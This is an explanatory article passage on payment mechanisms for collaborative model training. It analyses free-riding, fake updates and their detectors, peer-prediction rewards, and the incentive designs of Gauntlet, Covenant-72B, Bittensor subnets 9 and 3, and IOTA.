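A payer with a fixed budget has to give up some of the data instead. Suppose X, Y and Z now hold different datasets that are equally useful, and the payer wants to buy as many as possible for 12. X and Y have the lowest costs, 8 in total, but paying each of them the threshold set by Z's cost would take 16. Under a simple truthful rule, the payer finds the largest number of sellers, k, whose stated costs are all at most 1/k of the budget. Each of them then receives either that fraction of the budget or the next seller's stated cost, whichever is lower. Here the payer buys from X and Y and pays each 6.

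With a budget of 9, the payer could still cover the real costs of X and Y. But half the budget is 4.50, which is less than Y's cost of 5, so the payer buys only from X, for 5. It cannot spend the remaining 4 without giving somebody a reason to lie, so it gets only half the data its budget could have covered.

Ayyoubzadeh (2025) proposes a mechanism for buyers with limited cash. It combines a Myerson-style threshold payment that stays within the budget with a score for the quality and effect of each contribution. If cash is short, contributors also receive a contract that gives them a share of future revenue or rights to use the model. A setting for the buyer's available cash determines how much of the reward is deferred. The deferred shares are proportional to marginal contributions, weighted by quality, so a contributor who can inflate that measure would be overpaid for as long as the model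 earned money.

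## Free-riding

Covering contributors' costs is not enough to keep a project going, because a company can spend even less by using a shared model that others built. Payment encourages people to help build a model instead of waiting for it, but it also tempts them to register as contributors and collect a share of the money for updates that contain no work.

### Waiting for others to build the model

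Suppose ten companies could each add data to a model that anyone may download. Preparing the data costs a company 3 and improves the model by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten contribute, each gets 10 for a cost of 3, a net gain of 7. A company that drops out saves 3 and loses only the 1 its own data would have brought it, so it gains 9 while the other nine each gain 6. Not contributing leaves a company 2 better off however many others contribute, so without payment nobody contributes and all ten gain nothing.

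Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) describes jointly trained models as public goods. In the example, any payment above 2 per contribution would persuade all ten companies to take part, at a total cost of a little over 20 for a model worth 100 to them together. Collecting the 20 is hard because a company that refuses to pay into the fund can still download the model. The money has to come from outside, or from members who have signed a contract.

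Companies also choose how much to contribute. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) assumes that each party wants an accurate model and pays a fixed cost for every data point it collects. In a simple version of the paper's formula, a model trained on m points has an accuracy of 1 − 2/√m, and perfect accuracy is worth 1. A party whose data cost 0.001 per point stops at 100 points, where its accuracy is 0.8, because one more point would cost more than the added accuracy is worth.

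If ten such parties pool their data and all receive the resulting model, the 101st point is still worth less than 0.001 to whoever collects it, so together they stop at 100, just as one party would alone. They would be best off with about 464 points, because each point benefits all ten. If costs differ, only the party with the lowest cost collects anything. A party whose cost is 0.008 per point would collect 25 points alone, but it adds none to a pool of 100. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding.

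Procaccia and colleagues show that even more effort can go to waste when the parties hold different kinds of data. Suppose 99% of the patients at Alice's clinic have illness A and 1% have illness B, while at Bob's clinic the proportions are reversed. Both need a model that recognises both illnesses, and one labelled case of an illness is enough to learn it. If each contributes one case, they have a 98% chance of covering both illnesses. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 390 cases of her own to be equally sure. She cannot collect fewer without losing the model she needs, and Bob has no reason to help, so the arrangement lasts.

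They propose that a planner work out the cheapest set of contributions that meets everyone's needs and reimburse each party for its share. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but they give a fast method for finding a set that costs more than the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. A party that gets its costs back gains nothing by misdescribing its data. But the planner has to know the true costs, which parties may misreport unless the payment rule rewards honesty, and somebody has to supply the money.

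### Weaker models for weaker contributors

A project can reward contributors with the model itself instead of money. The coordinator keeps the best version and gives each party one whose accuracy depends on how much that party contributed. It can make the weaker versions by training on part of the data or by adding noise to the weights. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) explains that copies of a model cost nothing to distribute, so the coordinator only has to decide how good a copy each party gets.

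The coordinator could promise each of the ten parties above an accuracy of 0.8 for 100 data points and slightly more than 0.001 extra for each further point. Each further point would then be worth more to a party than the effort of collecting it, so each party would collect about 260 points. The promised accuracy there is 0.96, the most that a pool of 2,600 points can deliver. The pool would be 26 times as large as it was when everyone received the same model.

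The parties themselves gain almost nothing, though. Each ends up with an accuracy of 0.96 at a cost of 0.26, a net value of 0.70. Working alone, it could have had an accuracy of 0.80 at a cost of 0.10, which is about the same net value. Karimireddy and colleagues aim to maximize the amount of data rather than the parties' gain, arguing that more data probably brings society the greatest long-term benefit.

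*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) uses a similar schedule. A party that contributes no more data than it would have collected for itself receives a model only as good as one it could have trained alone, so free-riding brings no benefit and no party loses by joining.

All these designs only work if the coordinator can withhold the good model, which is impossible once a project has published its weights, as Covenant-72B's developers did. Even a private federation has to trust its best contributors not to share their copies. A project could control access by dividing the weights among participants, as in Agora, but the model would then no longer be free for everyone to use. An open project is therefore left with money as the reward.

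### Faking an update

Once a federated project pays for updates, a participant can skip the training and make them up. Sending back the unchanged model is easy to spot, so a free-rider may send random numbers of a plausible size or resend an old update.

A free-rider can make a more convincing fake using only the shared models that the coordinator sends out. It subtracts the previous shared model from the current one and submits the difference. This difference is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round, so it looks like a genuine update. If several free-riders do this, each adds a little noise so that their submissions aren't identical.

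Some free-riders do train, but on very little data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates one that copies a handful of examples until its dataset looks as large as the others'. A rule that pays by dataset size would pay it in full. The paper instead estimates contributions from the updates and flags outliers. With one free-rider among five participants, the method detected free-riders less often early in training and sometimes flagged an honest participant.

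Participants can also train honestly at first and start free-riding later. Nakamura (2026) studies this behaviour in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*. An organisation might switch because its budget shrinks or because it wants to build a good record before it cheats.

In an earlier detection method, each participant sends a grid of counts along with its update. For every weight in one layer of the model, the grid records how many training steps moved that weight by more than the average amount. Five steps of real training produce a mixture of counts from 0 to 5. Someone who skipped the training has to make up the grid, and the obvious way to fake it gives only 0s and 5s. The coordinator flags grids that look unlike the others.

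This detector adds up the grids over all rounds, so a few honest rounds can hide later cheating. Nakamura had 30% of the participants stop training after two rounds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the detector's F1 score against four kinds of fake submission ranged from 0.20 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect, even though the participants held similar data. Using only the current round's grid raised the score above 0.9 against some of the noisy fakes, but the score stayed at 0.20 against participants who submitted the difference between two shared models.

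Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, relies on the coordinator also having those shared models. In every round, the coordinator computes the grid a free-rider would get by subtracting the models. It measures how closely each submitted grid resembles that one and how far each is from the other participants' grids. It then looks for a clearly separate group of participants, and accuses the group only if at least half its members exceed a threshold on one of the two measures.

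In the main tests, one of ten participants stopped training after the second round. Nakamura tried five kinds of fake contribution on four datasets, with the data divided evenly or unevenly, for 40 settings in total. S2-WEF's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.861 in the other. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images, the earlier detector without accumulation caught none of the participants who subtracted shared models, while S2-WEF scored 0.98. S2-WEF also scored above 0.95 when up to 40% of participants were free-riding.

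S2-WEF did less well when nobody was cheating. It wrongly accused honest participants 8.8% of the time on a dataset about incomes and 9.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. With ten participants, that is nearly one false accusation per round. Excluding the accused changed the model's average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But if an accusation also cancelled a participant's pay, honest participants would lose almost a tenth of their income from a project with no free-riders.

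The method also assumes that the coordinator is honest and that fewer than half of participants free-ride. Nakamura acknowledges that a participant could learn from its own honest rounds how to forge a convincing grid. Choosing the layer at random each round would make forgery harder. Nakamura has not yet tried the method on large language models.

### A private check that pays for noise

Detectors need to see what each participant submitted. Kim, Choi and colleagues point out in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) that strong privacy protection can make harmful manipulation harder to detect. MELLODDY's secure aggregation, which ruled out scoring, would also rule out detectors that need to see individual submissions.

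A project might try to get around this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A participant could prove that its quality score is high enough to deserve payment while keeping the score secret. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026) built two payment systems to see how this affects payments. One publishes every participant's score and pays in proportion to it. The other pays the same amount to everyone who proves a score of at least 50 out of 100, if their stakes are equal.

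They trained a small network of about 44,000 weights on MNIST for 20 rounds. The data was divided unevenly among 30 participants, and the coordinator picked ten of them at random each round. Five of the 30 were free-riders: two sent only zeros, two sent random noise, and one resent its update from five rounds earlier. The score measured how closely the direction of an update matched that of the round's average update. The table gives averages over three runs.

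| | Public graded score | Private pass-or-fail check |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riders' share of payments | 10.27% | 24.51% |
| Range of that share | 9.30–10.90% | 15.09–31.58% |
| Rounds in which free-riders took everything | 0 | 3 |
| Rounds in which nobody passed | 0 | 1.33 |

The free-riders made up 16.67% of the participants. They received less than that share of the money under the graded score and more under the private check. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If 20 honest participants score 75 each and ten free-riders score 50 each, payment in proportion to the score gives the free-riders 25% of the money, while equal payment to everyone who passes gives them 33%.

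But random noise should not have scored 50 in the first place. It did so because the average update contains each participant's own update. Noise has nothing in common with the other nine updates, so its score is roughly

length of the noise / (10 × length of the average update)

expressed as a fraction of 100. The noise had a length of about 2.1 throughout. In round 2 of one run the average update had a length of 1.73, so the formula gives a score of 12. As the model improved there was less left to learn, and by round 18 the average had shrunk to 0.31, which gives 68. Sendros and colleagues measured almost exactly these scores. Meanwhile the honest participants' average score fell from 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five. In the last four rounds of this run, only free-riders sending noise passed the check, and they took all the money.

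The graded score has the same flaw. From about round 16, noise scored higher than honest updates, so the public system also paid more for noise. The free-riders' overall share stayed low because they had earned so little earlier, but it would probably rise in a longer run.

The coordinator could fix this error by comparing each update with the average of the others, which would bring the score for noise close to zero. Sendros and colleagues say this would require more complicated proofs. They also suggest stopping training earlier, or rating participants over many rounds, as Gauntlet does. None of these changes would stop the attack by Xu and colleagues, which relies on predicting the next shared model.

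The private system had another weakness, which the free-riders in the experiment did not use. Nothing tied a proof to the score the coordinator had calculated, so a participant could in principle make up a score and prove that it was high enough. Sendros and colleagues propose having the coordinator sign each score.

### Paying for agreement

Sometimes the parties have no test set that they all trust, or cannot share one for legal reasons. *Peer prediction* pays participants according to how well their reports match one another. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to federated learning, but its method still relies on the project holding some test data. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no test data.

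Paying for agreement alone would not work, because everybody could give the same answer every time. Witt and colleagues therefore pay for agreement on the same item and subtract agreement on different items:

pay = [same answer to the same item] − [same answer to different items]

Each bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. Suppose participants label photos, half of cats and half of dogs, and an honest participant is right 80% of the time. Two honest participants labeling the same photo agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they label different photos, they agree half the time. This table shows what a participant can expect when its partner is honest.

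| Report | Agreement on the same photo | Agreement on different photos | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 0.68 | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| Always "cat" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Opposite of the honest label | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

An older rule, correlated agreement, pays for any pair of answers that occurs more often than chance. A participant that always reverses its labels earns full pay, because when it answers "dog", its partner reliably answers "cat". The coordinator also needs everybody's reports to work out which pairs occur more often than chance. The new rule counts only exact matches, which removes both problems as long as participants are right more often than wrong.

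Witt and colleagues apply this to model training by treating each weight as an item and the direction in which a participant's update moves it, up or down, as the answer. The coordinator only has to compare two lists of signs, so it needs no test data or extra training runs.

The rule was tested on four language models, which participants were adapting to general questions, finance, medicine and programming. Over ten rounds, honest updates earned between about +0.21 and +0.45 on average, depending on the task. Updates of zeros or random numbers earned about zero, and updates with all the signs reversed earned between −0.37 and −0.46. An update with a quarter of its values replaced by random ones earned about half the honest reward, so faking part of the work reduced the reward by a larger share than it reduced the work.

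Updates earned less as they got older, but they still earned something, so a participant could train in one round, resend the result two rounds later and collect part of the reward for no further work. The tests also left out the fake update that caused Nakamura's predecessor so much trouble, which is the difference between the last two shared models. That difference reflects what everybody did in the previous round, so it would probably agree with honest updates fairly well.

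The language model tests were also easy in other ways. Every participant had an equal, random share of the same data, and only two took part in each round. The researchers compared each fake with one honest update, so these tests cannot show how well the rule works against groups of cheats or with unusual data.

### Collusion and unusual data

Witt and colleagues analyse collusion mathematically. If a fraction λ of participants reverse their labels and honest participants have an error rate of α, an honest participant expects

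(1 − 2λ) × [½ − 2α(1 − α)]

With the 20% error rate from the photo example, honest pay is 0.18 if nobody cheats, 0.09 if a quarter of participants reverse their labels, and nothing if half do. If fewer than half reverse their labels, honest participants still earn more than the cheats, but their pay may no longer cover the cost of training. If more than half do, the reversed labels become the standard and honest participants earn less than the cheats.

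This calculation assumes that each cheat distorts an answer it worked out separately. Colluders can earn more by sending the same update. Two identical updates match on every item, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the coordinator compares them, whereas two honest participants earn 0.18 each. Suppose one party holds two of ten names, training honestly under one and submitting a copy under the other. Averaged over comparisons with the other nine names, each of its names earns 0.22. The party collects 0.43 for work that would have earned it 0.18 under a single name.

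The colluders do not need to train. If four of the ten names send the same list of random signs, each earns 0.17, while each of the six honest participants earns 0.10. A minority can therefore earn more than honest participants if it can coordinate item by item. Cheats can avoid a search for identical updates by changing some of the signs in each copy. If each of two copies reverses a different random tenth of its signs, the pair still earns 0.32. Gauntlet has its own test for copied updates. Witt and colleagues suggest deposits or restricted registration as a defence against false names, and leave tests of such attacks to future work.

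The method also works less well for participants whose data differ from everyone else's. Witt and colleagues divided MNIST among five participants in increasingly uneven mixes of digits. Honest participants always earned more than cheats, but in the most uneven division the honest reward was only 0.039. If two participants each have pictures of only one class, and the classes differ, each learns to always answer with its own class, and the reward drops to zero. Witt and colleagues regard this as correct, because people with no knowledge in common cannot check each other's work. Every method that relies on agreement has this limit.

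Paying for agreement can penalize a contributor for being right, which is a serious drawback for a payer. Hospital C, the one with rare records, added 6 points to a model that already had A's and B's data. Suppose that two rare illnesses are equally common in a set of scans and hard to tell apart. C identifies them correctly 90% of the time, while the other hospitals, misled by their more ordinary cases, are right only 30% of the time. C then agrees with another hospital on 34% of the scans, compared with 50% by chance, so its expected pay is −0.16 even though it is usually right. A project that pays for agreement would have to reward C in some other way, such as by paying a fixed price per record or using a test set that includes rare illnesses.

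## Paying for compute and finished models in open training runs

A payer often knows exactly what a rented computer should calculate, whereas it can rarely check a hospital's records. It can use *verification*, which means confirming that a participant did the prescribed calculation and paying a set rate for it, or *valuation*, which means letting the participant choose the method and paying for the improvement in the model.

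Suppose a training run asks each participant to compute an update from 400,000 text tokens. (A text token is a word or part of a word, not a blockchain token.) Under verification, a participant that processes 800,000 earns nothing extra and may fail the check, because its answer differs from the expected one. Under valuation, it earns more if the loss falls further. But valuation also exposes the participant to a risk it can't control, because it earns less if the assigned text happens to teach the model little. Under verification, it would still earn full pay. Lidin and colleagues chose valuation for Gauntlet because they wanted participants to compete and to find better methods than the prescribed one.

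*Proof-of-learning*, a verification method from 2021, has a checker recompute part of a training run instead of all of it. Spot checks can come too late when different machines hold different slices of a model, as in Agora, because a corrupted signal travels from slice to slice and can wreck training within a few steps. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the slices. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it and flags any machine whose output strays too far from that average. This avoids repeating the work, which would tie up half the machines. In runs with up to 176 machines and 4 billion weights, the method caught the most damaging attacks more reliably than the weak ones. That makes sense for protecting a model, but a free-rider who submits plausible fake output would still earn as much as everyone else.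 The method also needs a starting period with only honest machines and an honest majority in every slice afterwards.

### Gauntlet, step by step

Gauntlet starts from the loss score, which compares the shared model's loss before and after a participant's update. The validator applies the update at a smaller step than the model will take, because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many, and at full size even a decent one can overshoot and raise the loss. Scoring takes far less computing than training, since the validator only runs the model on a few samples of text.

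Raw loss scores are hard to compare between rounds. Suppose A and B lower the loss by 0.010 and 0.006 in one round and by 0.003 and 0.002 in the next. If the validator checked only B in the first round and only A in the second, B would look twice as good, although A did better in both rounds. The validator therefore ranks a few participants against each other in each round and enters only the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. A's rating rises whenever it beats the others checked in the same round.

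Copying is the next problem. Participants have to download one another's updates to keep their models in step, so a participant could upload somebody else's update as its own, or register twice and submit the same update under both names. Either way, the loss score would be good. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own text in every round, and the validator measures whether the update helps that text more than it helps randomly chosen text. It keeps a running average of the results:

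μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the update helps the assigned text more, −1 if it does not)

Here γ sets how slowly the average changes. If an honest participant's update passes this test in 90% of rounds, μ settles near 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copier's update comes from someone else's text, so it passes about half the time and μ stays near 0.

The validator also runs cheap checks on a larger number of participants. It looks at whether each update arrived during a short upload window and has the right format. Each participant also sends a tiny sample of its model's weights, two from each block, and the validator calculates

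average difference from the validator's own weights / α

The shared update moves every weight by the same distance α in each round, so this ratio is roughly the number of rounds by which the participant's model has drifted. A ratio above 3 fails the check. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so four in a row cut it to about a third.

A participant's final score s is μ times its rating, so a copier with an excellent rating still scores close to zero. Its share of the payment is

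(s − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity over all participants

### What squaring does to false names

Lidin and colleagues square the scores so that a party with ten processors will pool them behind one good update instead of registering ten weak participants. Suppose the lowest score on the network is 0 and scores are proportional to computing power. One participant scoring 10 gets 10² = 100 before the division, while ten participants scoring 1 get 10 × 1² = 10 between them. If those ten were instead the lowest scorers, they would get nothing.

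The result depends on the assumption about ratings. A rating based on finishing order has no fixed relation to computing power, and extra data usually brings diminishing returns within a round. The table shows what one party would get before the division under different assumptions.

| Ten times the compute multiplies the rating by | One name with all the compute | Ten names with a tenth each |
|---|---|---|
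| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 3.16 (the square root of 10) | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |

If ratings grow more slowly than the square root of compute, a participant earns more by splitting their compute, even though ratings are squared. If ratings grow faster than that, squaring rewards size itself, and two honest participants would earn more by merging.

A party could also keep the benefits of pooling while using two names, by training a single update on the text assigned to both and uploading it twice. Each copy would improve the model more on its own assigned text than on random text, so both would usually pass the copying test and earn the rating of an update made with all the party's compute. In the table's first row, that is worth 200 instead of 100. This method works less well with more names, because each name's text makes up a smaller share of the update's training text. Comparing the uploads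 directly would catch exact duplicates but, as with near-copies of data, not altered ones.

Subtracting the lowest score could also let a party with mediocre participants gain by adding a very low-scoring one. If two participants score 10 and 1 and the lowest score is 0, they split the money 99 to 1. If someone registers a third participant that scores −10, the split between the first two becomes 77 to 23.

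In each round, only the updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants enter the model, each with equal weight. The other participants still earn something for their scores and are in effect on standby to replace any of the 15 who drop out.

### The first run

In the 1.2-billion-weight run, validators could evaluate five participants per round. Lidin and colleagues gave everyone a script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but made the rounds long enough for a single Nvidia H100 processor to handle more. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on 15 machines, at 400,000 tokens each, using AdamW, a standard training algorithm that needs a fast connection between machines.

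The two models performed similarly. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both scored 51.0. On PIQA, which covers everyday physics, the Gauntlet model scored 71.4 and the AdamW model 71.9, and on a set of easy school science questions they scored 59.2 and 58.9. Both runs drew on the same collection of text, but possibly in different amounts. The AdamW model was trained on 120 billion tokens, and Lidin and colleagues estimated that the Gauntlet participants processed between 100 and 200 billion.

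The loss fell faster than AdamW's in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments worked, by leading participants to process extra data or tune their settings to lower the loss at once. The loss score rewards only immediate improvement, so it misses changes that would help a thousand rounds later. The early lead was gone by the end of the run, as one would expect if some participants tuned for quick gains, though its disappearance could have other causes.

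Lidin and colleagues also simulated three participants: one that followed the script, one that processed twice as much text, and one that paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. Individual loss scores fluctuated, but the ratings soon ranked the participant that processed the most text first and the one with the outdated model last. The simulation supports the ranking step, but none of the three participants was trying to cheat, so the copying test, which is aimed at dishonest participants, still lacks a controlled trial.

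### Covenant-72B

The successor run was sixty times larger. According to Lidin and colleagues, at least 70 different participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the run used 16.9 of those updates, with a cap of 20. Each participant trained on its own for 20 minutes per round, compressed its update more than 146-fold, and spent about 70 seconds exchanging it, so the processors were busy 94.5% of the time.

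A participant whose update improves the model more on random text than on its assigned text now gets a negative score, which is a harsher penalty than a lower average. The coordinator also now scales updates relative to their median size, instead of forcing them all to the same length as in the first run.

The finished model was trained on about 1.1 trillion text tokens. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models that companies had trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

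| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens in training | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (school and professional knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The models were trained on different text, so the table can't isolate the effect of the payment scheme. It does show that strangers paid in tokens can train a respectable model. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, though, and Import AI judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit dated in 2026.

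Payment did not secure steady participation. Fewer participants than planned took part around the middle of the run, so the developers had to hold the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to reach their target amount of text. Standby capacity was also expensive, since nearly a third of the submitted updates never entered the model. Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos, which runs a competing project, estimates in *Orion-100B* that a participant's eight B200 processors cost about $50 an hour to rent. At that price, the average of 7.5 unused participants would have cost $375 an hour. Cruz also uses the $50 estimate to argue that almost nobody can afford to join a run that is formally open to everyone.

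The high price also weakened the case for valuation. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, which summarises one of the team's broadcasts, reports that token prices and hardware costs left participants little room to optimise, and that performance stopped improving as it had in smaller runs. If participants can do little more than follow the supplied script, a scheme that pays for better methods adds the noise of valuation but produces little innovation. The team therefore planned separate competitions for parts of the system, including new training algorithms.

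Several jobs stayed with trusted parties. The validator picked the updates for each round, and all updates passed through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. The developers selected and prepared the training text, adjusted the learning rate by hand when progress stalled, and did the final training on 14.8 billion tokens to turn the model into a chat assistant. Gauntlet paid only for the training before that final stage. It doesn't block updates that lower the loss but do harm in other ways.

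### Winner takes all on subnet 9

Bittensor calls its sub-markets *subnets*. Gauntlet ran on subnet 3. Subnet 9, which Macrocosmos runs, started by paying for finished models. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes a design in which each miner trained a whole language model on any data it liked, within a size limit. To be eligible for payment, miners had to publish their models on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. Validators then tested all the models on the same random sample of a huge public text collection.

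Miners could read the validators' code, so they could have memorised a fixed test set, but the random sample made this impractical. Copying was easier, because anyone could download the best model, change it slightly and beat the original on some samples by luck. Macrocosmos therefore gave older models an advantage. With a margin of 1%, for example, an older model with an error of 3.00 is treated as if its error were 2.97, and a newer model has to get below 2.97 to beat it.

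The validators calculated each model's *win rate*, the fraction of its comparisons that it won, and turned the rates R into payment weights:

share of model i = e^(Rᵢ/T) / sum of e^(R/T) over all models

With T = 0.01, a model that wins 80% of its comparisons gets about 20 times the share of one that wins 77%. Macrocosmos set T at this level to give the best model 96% of the weight.

Miners produced models of 700 million and 7 billion weights that did better on this kind of test than GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B, two established models of similar size. But a later Macrocosmos paper, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), reports that the payment rule encouraged *model hoarding*, meaning that miners kept their models to themselves. A miner whose model is already winning has 96% of the weight, so it gains almost nothing by publishing a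 better one and would only help rivals catch up. It does better to wait until another miner overtakes it.

The margin that protects against copying also makes hoarding worse. If the margin is 1% and two miners each find a different improvement of 0.6%, neither can win alone. Publishing would earn each of them almost nothing, so they have no reason to share their improvements, even though the two combined could win. A smaller margin would help them, but it would also help copiers.

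Winner-takes-all pay leaves contributors little to gain from entering under several false names. Ten mediocre models earn no more than one, and a second copy of the winning model adds little to its owner's pay, since the weight on the best model is already close to the maximum. But everyone in second place or below pays the full cost of training a model and earns almost nothing.

### IOTA's shift to paying for work

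Quinque and colleagues replaced the contest with a single shared model that miners train together. A central *orchestrator* splits the model into layers and assigns one to each miner. Text enters at the first layer, each miner passes its results to the next, and the corrections travel back. Because each miner has only part of the model, none can keep the whole model to itself or needs a machine big enough to hold it.

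This design paid miners for verified work. A validator secretly picked a miner at random and repeated its calculations. If the results matched, the miner earned a fixed amount for every backward pass (the step that computes corrections) it had completed. Ten machines would therefore earn the same whether registered under one name or ten. Because the checks were secret, miners couldn't tell when they could cheat undetected. However, validators had to duplicate work, and Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that the design gives miners no power to improve the algorithm, which Gauntlet pays them to do.

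Scores also expired after a set period. A long period gives steadier pay but lets bad miners stay longer. Simulations suggested that the whole system would have to synchronise several times an hour to keep the period under ten hours.

Miners who hold the same layer also have to average their results, and one who does this dishonestly could spoil the layer for everybody. IOTA divides the weights into as many pieces as there are pairs of miners and has each pair average one piece. Each miner therefore shares a piece with every other miner, and a cheat's results differ from those of all its honest partners. A piece is lost only if both members of its pair fail. If 5 of 50 miners drop out, (5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or 0.8%, of the weights are lost. This redundancy doubles the averaging work for each piece. Miners see only their own assignments, which makes collusion harder.

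### CLASP

Repeating a miner's calculations shows whether it did the work, but not what the work was worth. To estimate that, Quinque and colleagues propose CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways). The orchestrator sends each text sample through a random chain of miners, one per layer, and records the chain and the final loss. A miner's score is the average loss of the samples that passed through it, and an unusually high average suggests a bad miner.

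The evidence is a toy simulation with five layers of five miners and no language model. The simulated losses average 4.5 and typically vary by 0.2, and a malicious miner raises both figures by 10%. The malicious miners stood out clearly, but that follows almost directly from the assumed 10%, because a rise of 0.45 is more than twice the normal variation and a couple of samples are enough to detect it. A lazy miner that raised the loss by only 0.1% would be much harder to detect, requiring about 18,000 samples through that miner to put the difference three standard errors above zero. Quinque and colleagues expect real attacks to do far more damage than 10%, which may be true of sabotage but not of free-riding.

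A payer that used CLASP's averages to set pay would reward some honest miners for another miner's misconduct. Suppose one miner in the third layer is malicious and all the others are honest. Samples that pass through an honest miner in the third layer avoid the malicious one, so that honest miner's average is 4.50. A miner in any other layer sends a fifth of its samples through the malicious miner, so its average is 4.50 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 4.59. Honest miners in the third layer therefore look better than equally honest miners elsewhere. Quinque and colleagues welcome this because it makes the malicious miner stand out more against its neighbours.

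The records also can't be used to compare the importance of different layers, because every sample passes through all of them. CLASP differs here from the Shapley value that inspired it, which compares groups with and without a member. CLASP also relies on accurate loss reports and on miners in different layers not coordinating. Quinque and colleagues left CLASP out of IOTA's first release.

### IOTA in practice

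IOTA launched in June 2025 with a target of 15 billion weights. Cruz writes that it collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. Macrocosmos spent most of the following year on a much smaller test model.

The pay rule has changed since the launch paper. According to Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, validators now score the signals that miners pass forward, using several tests at once. They check that a miner's output is consistent over time, agrees with that of others on the same layer, has the statistical shape of real training and shows no telltale repetition. CLASP is not among the listed checks. A miner's weight in the payout is

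(its score / all scores in the run) × (1 − b) × w × a

where b is the fraction of the run's rewards that the network withholds, w is the run's slice of the subnet's payments and a is the fraction of the period in which the run was active. A miner with 5% of the score, in a run that withholds 20% and has half the subnet's payments for the whole period, gets 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2%.

A faker now has to pass several tests, but they all check whether the output looks like honest work, so a miner that agrees with its neighbours because they all made the same mistake would pass. The same effort can also earn different amounts in different layers, since some layers produce more work that can be scored. The operators can multiply a miner's earnings by a factor of their choosing, remove a miner immediately, or ban all miners belonging to one party. Such bans are a remedy for false names that a truly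 permissionless network would not have.

For IOTA's largest test so far, Orion-100B, Cruz reports that Macrocosmos rented 48 graphics processors in five American data centres instead of relying on outside contributors. It trained a 100-billion-weight model on them for two days, at about 65% of the speed of machines in one building. The run used 1.1 billion text tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B used, because it was meant to test the training system and not to produce a useful model. Cruz lists open participation as a later step.

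Macrocosmos' *Auditor Payout System* also lets anyone look up why the project bought or rejected time on each processor for a run, the price, and the alternatives it turned down. When it buys computing power this way, the project pays an agreed price, much as Naggita and LaChance recommend for data.

### Subnet 3 returns to finished models

Subnet 3 has moved the other way. The Block reported that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, saying it would continue its work elsewhere. Jacob Steeves rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic within four days. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* quotes him, under his online name Const, promising a model with a trillion weights. Teutonic ran a contest between finished models from June to August 2026, and the first resulting model has 8.6 billion weights.

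dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the rules of the contest, in which miners use any data and methods they like to train challengers to the current best model, the "king". The evaluator runs both models on the same text, chosen by a formula that depends on the moment of submission, so a miner can't train on the test in advance. It calculates how much lower the challenger's loss is on each passage, then resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate a cautious lower limit on the average improvement. The challenger replaces the king only if that limit exceeds 0.0015.

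This is a more careful version of subnet 9's margin. A retouched copy of the king has an expected improvement of about zero, so it would have to beat both the minimum and the statistical test. The test wrongly passes roughly one in a thousand challengers whose true improvement is exactly the minimum. If the statistical assumptions hold, at most about two of the 203 successful challenges in the contest's 2,163 duels would be undeserved.

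The pace probably limits hoarding too. The title changed hands almost three times a day, so others would soon overtake a miner who held back an improvement to an old king. But if most of the money goes to the reigning king, as it did on subnet 9, a miner who had just won would still have little reason to publish its next improvement before someone dethroned it.

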